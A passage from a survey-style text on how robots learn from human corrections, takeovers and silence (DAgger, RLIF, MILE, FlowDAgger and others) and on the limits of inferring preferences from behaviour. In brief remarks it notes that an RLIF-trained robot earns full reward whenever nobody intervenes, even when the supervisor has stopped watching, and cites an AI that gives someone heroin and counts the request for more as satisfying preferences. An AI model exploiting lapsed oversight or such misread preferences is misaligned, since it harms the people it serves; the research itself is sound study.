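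Spencer and colleagues compared this with a method that learns only from what the supervisor does during takeovers. On a real right-hand turn, the takeover-only method stopped hitting walls after 223 samples of human driving, compared with 311 for the method that also used silence. But its training data were mostly emergency manoeuvres, and the car weaved through the turn. Its steering was almost twice as jerky as the supervisor's, while the other method came much closer to human driving. In simulation, with a program as the supervisor, learning from silence reduced the number of samples the car needed, both from the supervisor and in total.

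The human supervisor had practised stepping in consistently. In a separate driving simulation, the artificial supervisor gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so the car learned to treat some bad situations as good enough. Its performance stopped improving well before it drove as well as it could have. A supervisor who steps in too often also limits learning, because the car never gets into the varied situations it could learn from, while one who steps in too rarely gives it hardly any feedback.

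### When silence is informative

A fixed threshold leaves out much of what goes into the decision to step in. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, give the example of a robot moving fast towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. They also have to decide before they see what the robot does next, so they act on what they expect. The model therefore sets

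P(step in) = Φ(Q(own action) − Q(expected robot action) − c)

where Q is the value of an action by the person's lights and c is the effort of stepping in. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 for zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers. The full model averages over the actions the person might take, using the Boltzmann-rational model.

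The formula also gives the probability of silence, so a robot can use silence in Bayes' rule. Suppose the coffee robot is carrying a cup high above the table, and its owner is equally likely to mind or not. If the owner minds, lowering the cup is worth 2 more than keeping it high. Otherwise, both are worth the same. The owner says and does nothing.

| Situation | Chance of silence if the owner minds | Chance of silence if the owner doesn't mind | Belief in "minds" after silence |
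|---|---|---|---|
| Owner beside the robot (c = 1) | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Owner across the room (c = 3) | 0.84 | 0.999 | 0.46 |
| Owner beside the robot, expecting it to lower the cup by itself (c = 1) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Silence is good evidence only in the first row. When stepping in takes a lot of effort, people let many things they dislike go uncorrected. In the last row, the owner is waiting for the robot to do the right thing, so the robot can't learn anything from silence about the height they want. A robot that used the first row's figures in either of the other situations would wrongly conclude that the owner was happy.

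MILE learns what the person expects the robot to do together with the policy the person would follow, and the robot then uses that policy. Korkmaz and Bıyık had ten people supervise a robot arm fitting a block into a tight hole, and tested how well the model predicted their interventions. The model did better than a general neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always guessing that nobody would step in.

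The model accounts only for the current situation, although people may watch a mistake develop and wait to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that people predict the robot's behaviour accurately, which the researchers made easier by first showing everyone three of the robot's attempts.

### Whether people step in when they should

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliably people step in when a robot needs it. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. The robot was set to succeed in 75 per cent of attempts for half of the participants and 25 per cent for the other half. Participants believed the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them a bonus. In fact, it followed planned paths, and everyone received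 the full bonus.

People failed to correct 11.3 per cent of the poor robot's planned failures, compared with 2.8 per cent of the good robot's (p < 0.0001). They needlessly corrected 9.8 per cent of the good robot's planned successes, compared with 2.0 per cent of the poor robot's (p = 0.017). Both results were the reverse of what the researchers expected. They thought people would trust the good robot too much and miss some of its failures, and would distrust the poor robot and correct it needlessly.

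The result for missed corrections doesn't fit the study's other figures. The 30 people with the poor robot saw 1,440 planned failures and 480 planned successes, so at the reported rates they would have made about 1,290 corrections. The paper's counts for this group add up to 1,411, almost exactly the total expected if they had missed 2.8 per cent of the failures, the rate reported for the good robot. If the paper swapped the two rates, people missed more of the good robot's failures, as the researchers had predicted. But the reported shares of uncorrected attempts that were failures (4.1 per cent for the poor robot and 7.1 per cent for the good one) fit neither the reported rates nor the swapped ones, so it is unclear which robot's failures people missed more often. The result for unneeded corrections doesn't have this problem, although it varied a lot between participants.

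People also stepped in earlier with the good robot, except when its movements disguised where it was going. When the robots took the most direct path, people stepped in with an average of 14 per cent of the path remaining for the good robot and 5 per cent for the poor one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a good robot and react to the first sign of trouble, while they give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

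On either reading of the figures, how people step in depends on the robot's record as well as on what it is doing now. A learner that assumes people apply the same threshold to every robot will misinterpret some of their silence. The researchers point out that missed corrections do more harm than unneeded ones, because an unneeded correction still shows the robot the right hole, while silence during a failure can teach it that the failure was acceptable.

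When supervisors intervene also depends on their experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels and to redirect it once in each. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than experienced users, who gave the robot time to free itself. An early intervention could therefore mean that a novice saw the robot pause or that an expert saw it fail.

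The novices were about as confident as the experts, but their interventions did not significantly increase the area the robot explored. Only five participants were experts, so the size of these differences is uncertain. Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help when it needed it, which would also mean it had to infer less from people not intervening.

### Inferring the goal as a correction begins

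If people step in for a reason, the moment they choose should help a robot work out what they want. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested this in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, using 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm in the same shape-sorting task.

They first trained a neural network to predict when someone would step in, given the robot's planned path and the correct hole. The network used seven features of the movement, such as whether the arm headed straight for the hole and how smoothly it moved. It predicted interventions better than a network given only a measure of path efficiency, the feature closest to the usual Boltzmann-rational model. Leaving out the distance to the hole often improved the predictions, so people may pay more attention to how a robot is moving than to how far it has to go.

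The robot can then use these predictions to infer the goal. For each possible goal, it calculates how likely someone with that goal would have been to step in at the observed moment:

P(goal | time) ∝ P(time | goal, planned path)

Suppose the robot's path passes close to the blue hole and continues to the red one. Someone who wants the shape in the blue hole has no reason to step in until the arm moves past it, while someone who wants the green hole on the other side might step in much sooner. If the person steps in just after the arm passes the blue hole, blue is therefore more likely to be the target, even before they have moved the arm.

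A second model used where the person took hold of the gripper and which way they began to move it to predict where they would let go, then inferred the goal from that prediction. A third model combined the first two by multiplying their probabilities, with more weight on timing.

The combined model inferred the goal better than models using either source alone, provided the person stepped in during the first 90 per cent of the path. With corrections from the last tenth included, the combined model did worse than the model without timing. By then the gripper is usually close to the right hole, so where the person grasps it already shows the goal.

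Timing also added nothing once the robot knew where the person had let go of the gripper. Wang and colleagues had hoped that timing would help the robot learn more exactly which positions count as success, but people usually let go very close to the hole. In this task, timing let the robot infer the goal sooner but not more precisely. It might add more in tasks where the end of a correction reveals less.

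As before, multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two sources of evidence are independent once the goal and the planned path are known. In these data, timing was almost uncorrelated with the horizontal position of the grasp but had a correlation of −0.60 with its height. The researchers considered this harmless because the holes differed only in horizontal position. In a task where height mattered, such as carrying the coffee cup, the same model could count some evidence twice.

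### The run-up to a correction

A person watches the robot for some time before intervening. Wang and Fitzgerald's analysis uses the robot's movements throughout that period. Its 876 corrections come from the same shape-sorting data, and all occurred in the first 90 per cent of the planned path.

The researchers convert each correction into comparisons and train a neural network to assign values that fit them. The movement after the person steps in should have a higher value than the movement the robot had planned. The network can compare the two paths by their average values or at 30 matching points. For the time before the intervention, the researchers tried two assumptions. One is that the value falls at every step until the person steps in. The other is that it rises to a peak and then falls, as when a robot starts well and goes wrong later. The peak can't be observed, so the program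 alternates between estimating where it was and retraining the network.

The researchers tested the learned values in two ways. In the first test, the robot had to infer which point on a one-centimetre grid was the goal. Error was measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when the inferred probabilities match the target and grows as they diverge from it. In the second test, the robot had to forecast how many seconds remained until the person stepped in. The table gives the average errors from the stage when the researchers were choosing between versions of their models.

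| Comparisons used for training | Error in inferring the goal (KL divergence) | Error in forecasting the intervention (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected and planned paths as wholes | 0.703 | 1.12 |
| Corrected and planned paths point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 |
| Run-up, with value falling throughout | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Run-up, with value rising and then falling | 0.239 | 1.11 |

Comparing the corrected and planned paths point by point was best for inferring the goal, because averaging over a whole path hides the places where the two differ most. The run-up was best for forecasting, under the simpler assumption that the value falls throughout. The order of the values in the run-up also mattered, since shuffling them made forecasts significantly worse for five of the six models in the final comparison.

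The network inferred goals much more accurately than a weighted sum of the same features, which had an error of 1.574 even with point-by-point comparisons. Most of the update rules described earlier assume a weighted sum, but they were used with different features and tasks, so this result does not show that they would fail on those tasks.

One of the six models kept separate values for the run-up and the correction and used both. It had the lowest average error in inferring goals and was close to the best at forecasting, but it did not differ significantly in either test from the best model that used only one source. It did significantly better in both tests than a version of MILE that the researchers had adapted to learn values instead of a policy. Its results were about the same for people whose corrections were not in its training data, while the adapted MILE became worse at inferring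 those people's goals.

Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned values to control a robot. Good forecasts and goal estimates suggest that the values reflect something people care about, but a robot that tried to maximise them might still behave badly. The researchers also used the true goal in training and forecasting, and a robot in somebody's kitchen would not have that information. It is still an open question whether the method would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

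## Copying corrections compared with learning a reward from them

Most of the methods described so far use a correction to work out what the person wants, and then plan movements that fit. A robot can instead learn to do what the person did, which is called imitation learning. When the owner pushes the cup down, the robot records where the arm was and how the owner moved it, and trains its policy to make the same movement from similar positions. This method needs no list of features, no rationality coefficient and no assumption about what else the owner could have done.

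### Learning from takeovers

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. A person performs the task several times, and a program trains a policy to predict the person's action from what the robot observes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this can fail even when the predictions are good. The recordings contain only situations that the person got into. A small mistake puts the robot in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another mistake and move even further from the situations in the recordings.

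Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps along the person's usual path and never recovers after its first mistake, so every later step is also wrong. On average, about 37 steps will be wrong in a 100-step task and about 114 in a 200-step task. If the robot could recover at once, the averages would be 1 and 2. In general, for an error rate of ε and a task of T steps, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²ε.

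Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the robot get into trouble during training and asks the person what it should have done:

1. The person performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The robot attempts the task with that policy, and the program records every situation it reaches.
3. The person labels each situation with the action they would have taken there.
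4. The program adds the new labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole set and returns to step 2.

After enough rounds, the best of these policies has a total loss at most about uTε higher than the person's. Here ε is the error rate on the situations the robot itself reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the person takes over afterwards. If the person can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, as when the robot drops the cup, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for cloning.

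Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Recording more laps of a person's driving did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from further back, so its recordings contained no examples of getting past an obstacle from right beside it.

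People find DAgger's third step difficult. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues point out in *HG-DAgger* (2018) that drivers rely on feeling how the car responds, which they can't do if the car ignores their steering. Some versions of DAgger switch control between person and policy at random, which can feel like a delay in the steering and lead people to overcorrect. In the human-gated version, the policy drives until the person sees it get into an unsafe situation. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The program adds only the actions from these recoveries to its data before it retrains the policy.

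Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on steering around parked cars on a road. Each method started from the same 10,000 recorded actions and collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated version learned faster and more steadily than ordinary DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the policy took control more often. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the human-gated policy had no collisions and never left the road. Ordinary DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues consider the road test promising but too small to be conclusive.

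A drawback of learning only from recoveries is that most of the data are emergency manoeuvres, as they were for Spencer and colleagues' self-driving car. The human-gated method also needs a person who can recognise danger and react in time.

### Treating an intervention as a penalty

Copying a takeover assumes that the person handled it well. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLIF* that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it in the best way. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies this learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid that situation.

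RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) uses a person's decision to step in as a reward signal. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. Reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour with the highest total reward over time, so the penalty also counts against the earlier steps that led to the intervention. A car trained this way can learn to slow down earlier even if nobody showed it how.

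In simulation, Luo and colleagues varied the supervisors' skill, measured on a scale where a very good policy scores 100. In a task with a hopping robot, RLIF used a supervisor that scored about 15 to train a policy that scored 108, while human-gated DAgger reached 25. The comparison was not entirely even, because RLIF's supervisors stepped in when they judged the robot's action to be clearly worse than their own, whereas DAgger's stepped in when the action was merely different enough.

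RLIF relies on people stepping in at the right moments instead of on their acting well. In a test with a walking robot and a supervisor who scored about 20, RLIF scored 103 when the supervisor stepped in for good reason and 19 when the interventions came at random. Performance also dropped when the supervisor was a poor judge of the robot's actions. With a real person supervising, a robot arm fitted a peg into a tight hole in every test attempt after six rounds, which took 20 minutes. It unfolded a cloth with 95 per cent success after seven rounds.

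RLIF counts every intervention the same, so the robot cannot tell a serious problem from a slight one. Suppose the coffee robot's owner steps in twice on one route to lower the cup a little, and once on another to stop the robot hitting a guest. The routes score −2 and −1, so the robot prefers the one that endangers the guest. Bıyık adds in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that a uniform penalty loses information about how the person corrected the robot and what they were trying to achieve. MILE, described earlier, keeps some of this information by modelling why people step in. A robot trained with RLIF also gets the highest possible reward whenever nobody intervenes, even if its supervisor has stopped paying attention.

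### Robots trained on takeovers in 2025 and 2026

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train them on demonstrations of many tasks, but the models still often fail in a new workplace, and takeovers are one way to improve them there.

Many of these models generate a movement by starting from random numbers and transforming them step by step. With the same camera image, different starting numbers lead to different movements. When a person takes over, *FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs the transformation backwards to find the starting numbers that would have produced the person's movement. A small network then learns which starting numbers to supply in each situation, while the large model stays unchanged. Half of each training batch comes from the robot's own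 successful attempts, to keep the small network from learning only about emergencies.

They tested this on eight tasks with real robots, using 5 to 20 episodes with takeovers per task and 30 test attempts. Success rates rose on every task. Packing a toolbox went from 13 to 80 per cent after ten episodes, and stacking glassware from 26 to 76 per cent after five. Plug insertion improved less, from 60 to 72 per cent after 20. Retraining the whole model on extra demonstrations worked better for stacking Jenga blocks (90 per cent against 86), equally well for pushing a button, and worse for the other six tasks.

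Retraining the whole model can also destroy skills it already had. In a simulation, retraining on demonstrations of hammering raised the model's success at hammering from 40 to 80 per cent but cut its average success on five other tasks from 96 to 2 per cent. With FlowDAgger, success at hammering reached 84 per cent and the average on the other tasks was 88 per cent, although one of them dropped from 96 to 56 per cent. Murray and colleagues note that FlowDAgger can produce only movements the large model is already capable of, and that it may reproduce any consistent bias in people's corrections.

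Other developers combine takeovers with practice. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) trains a model from the robot company Physical Intelligence on demonstrations, takeovers and the robot's own attempts, including failures. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and a second network learns to predict how close the robot is to finishing. The training program uses these predictions to mark each recorded action as better or worse than expected. The policy learns from all the marked actions, and in use it is set to produce the better kind. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours without stopping. These results are for the whole method, so they do not show how much the takeovers contributed.

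### Using corrections to decide what to practise

Practice can also change what a robot needs to learn from a correction. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) worked with a humanoid robot that stacked trays and cups and inserted a marker into a narrow groove. Its policies usually brought the arm to the right place but failed in the last, precise part of the movement. A person watched eight to ten attempts at each task and used a handheld controller to add small adjustments when necessary.

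ARC (Adaptive Residual Correction) leaves the original policy unchanged and learns from the person's adjustments when and in which directions to correct it. One network learns to recognise the moments just before the person stepped in. A separate calculation finds the directions in which the person tended to move the arm. The arm has seven joints, but people moved them in coordinated ways, so two or three directions accounted for at least 96 per cent of the squared size of the corrections. The robot then tries adjustments on its own, only at those moments and in those directions. Reinforcement learning selects the ones that lead to success, without training the robot to reproduce the person's adjustments.

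Singh and colleagues compared ARC with a network that predicted the person's adjustment directly and applied it at the same moments. Each method had 12 attempts at each task.

| Task | Successes with the original policy | Successes when predicting the person's correction | Successes with ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Inserting a marker | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

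Predicting the person's correction worked worse on tray stacking than leaving the policy alone. Over all three tasks, it succeeded in 11 of 36 trials, about the same as the original policy's 12, while ARC succeeded in 27. Singh and colleagues explain that a person chooses a correction to recover from one particular situation, and that a correction that looks sensible at the time can still knock something else over.

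The experiment does not compare copying with ARC on equal terms, because the copying network could adjust all seven joints freely and did not practise. For a closer comparison, Singh and colleagues trained another copying network whose adjustments were restricted to ARC's directions and size limits. On 2,499 recorded moments, its typical adjustment was 3.7 times as large as ARC's, and its adjustments along the main direction often went the opposite way. They did not report how often this network completed the tasks. The results therefore show that a handful of corrections can be more useful as a guide to practice than as examples to copy, but copying might do better with more examples.

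ARC also needs to know whether each attempt succeeded. This is easy to judge when the task is stacking cups. But when success depends on how high the owner likes the cup, only the owner can supply the reward, which brings back the problem of inferring it.

### Combining corrections with an imperfect reward

A designer can often write down part of what matters and leave the rest to corrections. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) assume that both the written reward and the corrections contain errors. They hope the errors occur in different situations, so that each source can make up for the other's mistakes.

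Their method, ICoPro, repeats three phases. The agent first acts, and a person looks at short stretches of its behaviour and replaces an action here and there with a better one. The program then adjusts the agent's estimates of how valuable each action is, written Q, to fit the corrections. It does so by reducing the loss

max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a*)

where s is the situation, a* is the person's action, and the margin m(a) is 0 for that action and a fixed positive number for all others. Suppose an agent driving a car values keeping its speed at 3, braking at 2 and changing lanes at 1, the margin is 0.5, and the person says it should have braked. The loss is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, and it reaches zero only when braking is worth at least 0.5 more than either alternative.

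In the last phase, the agent learns from the designer's reward by ordinary reinforcement learning while the program keeps applying this loss. Reinforcement learning carries the corrected values back to earlier situations, so the agent also learns to avoid states where it would have to brake. In situations that nobody has corrected, the program uses the agent's own recent best choice as a label, which keeps the policy stable and reduces the number of corrections the agent needs.

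Jiang and colleagues tested this on Atari games and simulated motorway driving, with corrections for at most 1 per cent of the agent's steps. In most of the games, the combination did better than either source alone. In the boxing game, for example, the agent scored 2 when it learned only from the reward, 25 when it learned only from corrections, and 62 when it learned from both. The simulated teacher scored 66. The combination's performance held up when fewer than a quarter of the corrections were random actions. When half were random, it still did much better than a teacher making that many random moves would have.

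They also tested corrections from real people, with fewer than 500 in each task. In the game *Seaquest*, the player commands a submarine and can rescue divers, but the designer's reward never properly reflected these rescues. With people's corrections, the combined agent rescued an average of 3.2 divers per game, compared with 2.1 for an agent that only copied the same corrections. On the motorway, the combined agent crashed in 22 per cent of test drives and the copying agent in 41 per cent, although the copying agent drove slightly more slowly.

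These results support the idea that the two sources can compensate for each other, but Jiang and colleagues have not yet worked out when they will. If the designer forgot about the height of the cup and the owner always pushes it too low, neither source contains the information needed to correct the other.

### New layouts and wrong lessons

The main argument for learning a reward is that it can apply in situations where nobody has corrected the robot. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two robots that learned from the same takeovers. One retrained its policy to copy them, as in human-gated DAgger, and the other used them to infer a cost (a reward with the sign reversed).

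To infer the cost, their system also prompts the person to say what was wrong, for example that the mug should stay clear of the coffee machine. A model that handles both images and text proposes a formula for the cost and a condition for when it applies, such as only while the robot is placing the mug. The program then checks the recordings to confirm that the cost is higher just before the takeover than during the correction, and that the condition holds at some point before the person stepped in. If either check fails, the model revises its proposal. When the robot is in use, the original policy suggests several movements, and the robot predicts their results and picks the movement with the lowest cost.

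In simulation, with five to eight corrections per task, copying helped when the robot started with the objects arranged as they were when the person corrected it. Copying did not carry over to new positions or new kitchens, but the inferred costs did. In a separate test with a coffee mug in new positions, the robot with inferred costs succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts after eight corrections, and the copying robot in 28 per cent. Bahety and colleagues say in one place that the copying robot had the same number of corrections and in another that it had three times as many. On real robots, those using inferred costs completed 61 per cent of the stages of a task on average, compared with 35 per cent for the next best method.

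Some of this advantage probably came from the spoken explanations, which the copying robot could not use. In simulation, the robot with inferred costs also used the simulator's own physics to predict the effect of each movement. The comparison is still good evidence that a few explained corrections can be more useful for inferring a cost than as examples to copy. A robot that derived its reward from the task description alone did not generalise to new layouts either, so the corrections supplied information that the description lacked.

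A robot that learns a reward can apply its mistakes in new situations just as easily. The coffee robot that learned to value tilting from an accidental twist of its wrist would tilt cups in every room, while a copying robot would repeat the twist only in positions like the one where it happened. Bahety and colleagues limit this risk by attaching a condition to each cost, but they point out that a system can agree with the recorded takeovers without having understood the correction.

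Copying is also hard to improve on when the situation stays the same. In Mehta and Losey's user study, learning a reward beat copying people's movements in only one of three tasks. For a robot that packs the same toolbox every day, ten takeovers may be enough, and nobody has to decide which features matter or how rational the person correcting it is. Learning the reason for a correction is more useful for a household robot, which constantly encounters new tables and objects.

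A robot that copies corrections without a model of the person can still copy the person's errors, such as the low-seated coffee drinker's habit of pushing every cup too far. Correlation also remains a problem, because the robot's policy can learn to respond to something that happened to be present whenever the person acted.

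## Human error and the limits of inferring goals from behaviour

To serve the coffee drinker who pushes every cup too far, a robot has to separate what that person wants from the mistakes they make. It can observe only the pushes, which result from both, and more pushes of the same kind would not let it tell the two apart. Even if the person made no errors, their behaviour would leave part of their reward function undetermined.

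### What perfect behaviour leaves open

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Observed behaviour never fully identifies a reward function. Suppose someone at the kitchen cabinet can carry a cup straight to the table or rinse it at the sink first. This example discounts future rewards, as most models of planning do, multiplying a reward by a discount factor of 0.9 for each step of delay. Two invented reward functions then lead to the same choice.

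| Step | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet straight to table | 6 | 6 |
| Cabinet to sink | 1 | 10 |
| Sink to table | 6 | −4 |
| Value of the whole route by the sink | 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 | 10 − 0.9 × 4 = 6.4 |

Under both rewards, the route by the sink scores 6.4 and the direct route scores 6, so the person rinses the cup. With reward A, they like getting the cup to the table, whereas with reward B, they love going to the sink and dislike carrying the cup on from there. Reward B is reward A with 9 added to the first step and 10 subtracted from the second, and these changes cancel out after discounting. Researchers call this potential shaping.

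Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping its expected reward the same. Suppose a vending machine delivers coffee or tea with equal probability. Someone who values coffee at 4 and tea at 0 expects 2 from the machine, and so does someone who values both at 2, or tea at 4 and coffee at 0. All three would use the machine equally often, so their visits don't reveal which drink they prefer.

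As long as the world stays the same, these ambiguities do no harm, because the same behaviour is best under every candidate reward. But if the owner refills the machine so that it delivers coffee three times in four, the machine is worth 3 to the first person, 2 to the second and 1 to the third. Watching people in several worlds can therefore remove some of the ambiguity, as Larian and colleagues proved for other kinds of feedback.

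Perfect behaviour also reveals only which policies are best, not how the worse ones compare. Someone who never errs takes the route by the sink whether the direct route is worth 6 or −100. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes takes the direct route, and does so less often the worse it is, so we can infer how much worse it is from how often they take it. If people really are Boltzmann-rational, unlimited observations of their behaviour would be enough to infer how they would rank every policy.

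### Many explanations for the same behaviour

So far the learner has known how the person turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when it doesn't. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R and a planner p, which is the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. If π is the person's policy, then

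p(R) = π

They assume that the learner already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so it could learn nothing more by watching. Its task is to infer the reward function R from π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. The coffee drinker who wants cups 20 centimetres above the table but pushes them down to 10 illustrates the problem. The accompanying table lists five explanations for these pushes.

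| What the person wants | How the person acts |
|---|---|
| 20 centimetres is the best height | Aims for the best height, but sees every cup as 10 centimetres higher than it is |
| 10 centimetres is the best height | Aims for the best height and makes no error |
| 20 centimetres is the worst height | Aims for the worst height, and sees every cup as 10 centimetres higher than it is |
| All heights are equally good | Pushes cups to 10 centimetres out of habit |
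| Making exactly the pushes they make | Always takes the action that is most rewarding at that moment |

The explanations in every row predict the same pushes. Watching the drinker in other kitchens would not show which explanation is right, though it could with the vending machine, because each explanation can also be made to fit whatever the drinker does there.

If behaviour does not rule out any reward function, a robot that relies on behaviour alone has no protection against serious mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the robot does, there is some possible reward function under which it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose under any reward function.

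### Why simplicity does not pick out the right explanation

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would work for inferring goals from behaviour. They measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Any pair of planner and reward has to reproduce the person's policy when the planner is run on the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last two explanations in the table come very close to this minimum. A programmer with a description of the policy can write either of them by adding a short instruction, such as "ignore the reward and do this". If the description were a million characters long, the instruction might add a few dozen.

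The third explanation reverses both parts of the first, so the person wants the opposite and chooses the worst option for getting it. Writing this down takes only two extra minus signs, so it is almost as simple as the first explanation. A learner that prefers simple explanations therefore can't tell a person's reward from its opposite.

The remaining step, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove, is to show that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to state how large each bias is in each situation. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Dividing each price into preference and bias takes information that even a complete record of prices lacks, and people disagree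 on how to do it. Judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and even one person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

This step is the easiest to doubt, because someone might yet find a compact theory of human error. Complexity also depends on the programming language, and the sensible explanation could have the shortest code in a contrived language. But even with a compact theory, the reversed explanation would be just as simple, as long as a minus sign takes little code in the language used.

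### What normative assumptions add

People routinely judge what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong, and they often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" concern which rewards a person is likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

Weak assumptions are enough to reject the absurd explanations of the coffee drinker's behaviour. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the third row, and assuming that they want something beyond carrying out their own habits rules out the last two. Choosing between the first two rows takes a more specific assumption. Suppose the drinker stands up and pushes the cups to 20 centimetres. If sitting down shouldn't change the height a person prefers, the pushes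 from the chair were mistakes. Without that assumption, the learner could just as well conclude that this person likes cups lower when sitting down.

The problem remains if the learner starts with a list of plausible human preferences and updates it by Bayes' rule. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* points out that the learner also needs a rule connecting behaviour with preferences, and that almost all the difficulty lies in this rule. In the essay's example, an AI that assumes people know their own reward and pursue it with only random errors might give someone heroin, see them ask for more and count this as satisfying their preferences. A reader objected that an AI that treats the person's reward as fixed but unknown would have no reason to change the person to make them easier to satisfy, but agreed that it could still misunderstand the request for more.

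### Doing better than the person

Christiano's easy goal inference problem assumes a complete table of human behaviour. A robot could imitate a person by looking up what they would do in this table. Christiano argues that inferring a reward is worthwhile mainly when a machine should do better than people, and that the improvement then comes entirely from the model of their errors. This model determines which parts of the behaviour the machine should keep and which it should drop.

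Machine learning normally selects models by how accurately they predict data. That standard can't help here, because a model could perfectly predict the coffee drinker's pushes without identifying that they are ten centimetres too far. Christiano also doubts that there is always an answer to what a perfect version of a person would do. The goal that evolution shaped the human brain to achieve is most likely reproductive success, which people don't want a robot to infer from their behaviour.

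He accepts that the problem is manageable in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Carrying a cup to a table is similar, which helps explain why the robots described earlier learned so much from so few pushes. He does not expect the same methods to work for designing a city or running a company.

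### Misreading actions, information and plans

Real data are much more limited than Christiano's table. Steinhardt and Evans describe how a learner with a wrong model of people can misinterpret them even when it predicts most of their actions correctly.

A learner may be wrong about what someone did or could have done. If it wrongly assumes that a person could have done something, it may infer that they strongly wanted to avoid it, much as in Freedman and colleagues' work on choice sets. Recordings add the problem of deciding what counts as an action. Suppose a video shows an attacker hitting a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Labelling the second blow as an action assumes that it is evidence of the pilot's values. The video can't confirm this, because it doesn't show what went on in the pilot's mind.

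A learner can also make wrong assumptions about what people know. If someone walks to a café and finds it closed, a learner that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a medicine that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

Inferring goals from long-term plans is harder still. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last possible day. A perfectly rational person would do it at once or never. After she had put it off for six days, a learner that assumed rational choice with random noise was very confident that she didn't care about the task. When she did it, the learner attributed all her behaviour to noise, and its estimate of how much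 she cared returned to about where it had started. A second learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a bias that gives disproportionate weight to rewards and costs in the near future, so that tomorrow always looks like a better day to start. This learner never became confident that Alice didn't care.

Alice's task lasted only nine days. Suppose instead that someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A learner that mistakes the means for the end, and concludes that this person enjoys boring work, predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A learner that understands the plan could predict all 100, but if it gets two days wrong for unrelated reasons, it scores only 98. Selecting for accuracy would then favour the learner that has misunderstood the person. Much of the available data also consists of short observations of many different people, which don't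 show anyone's plan from beginning to end.

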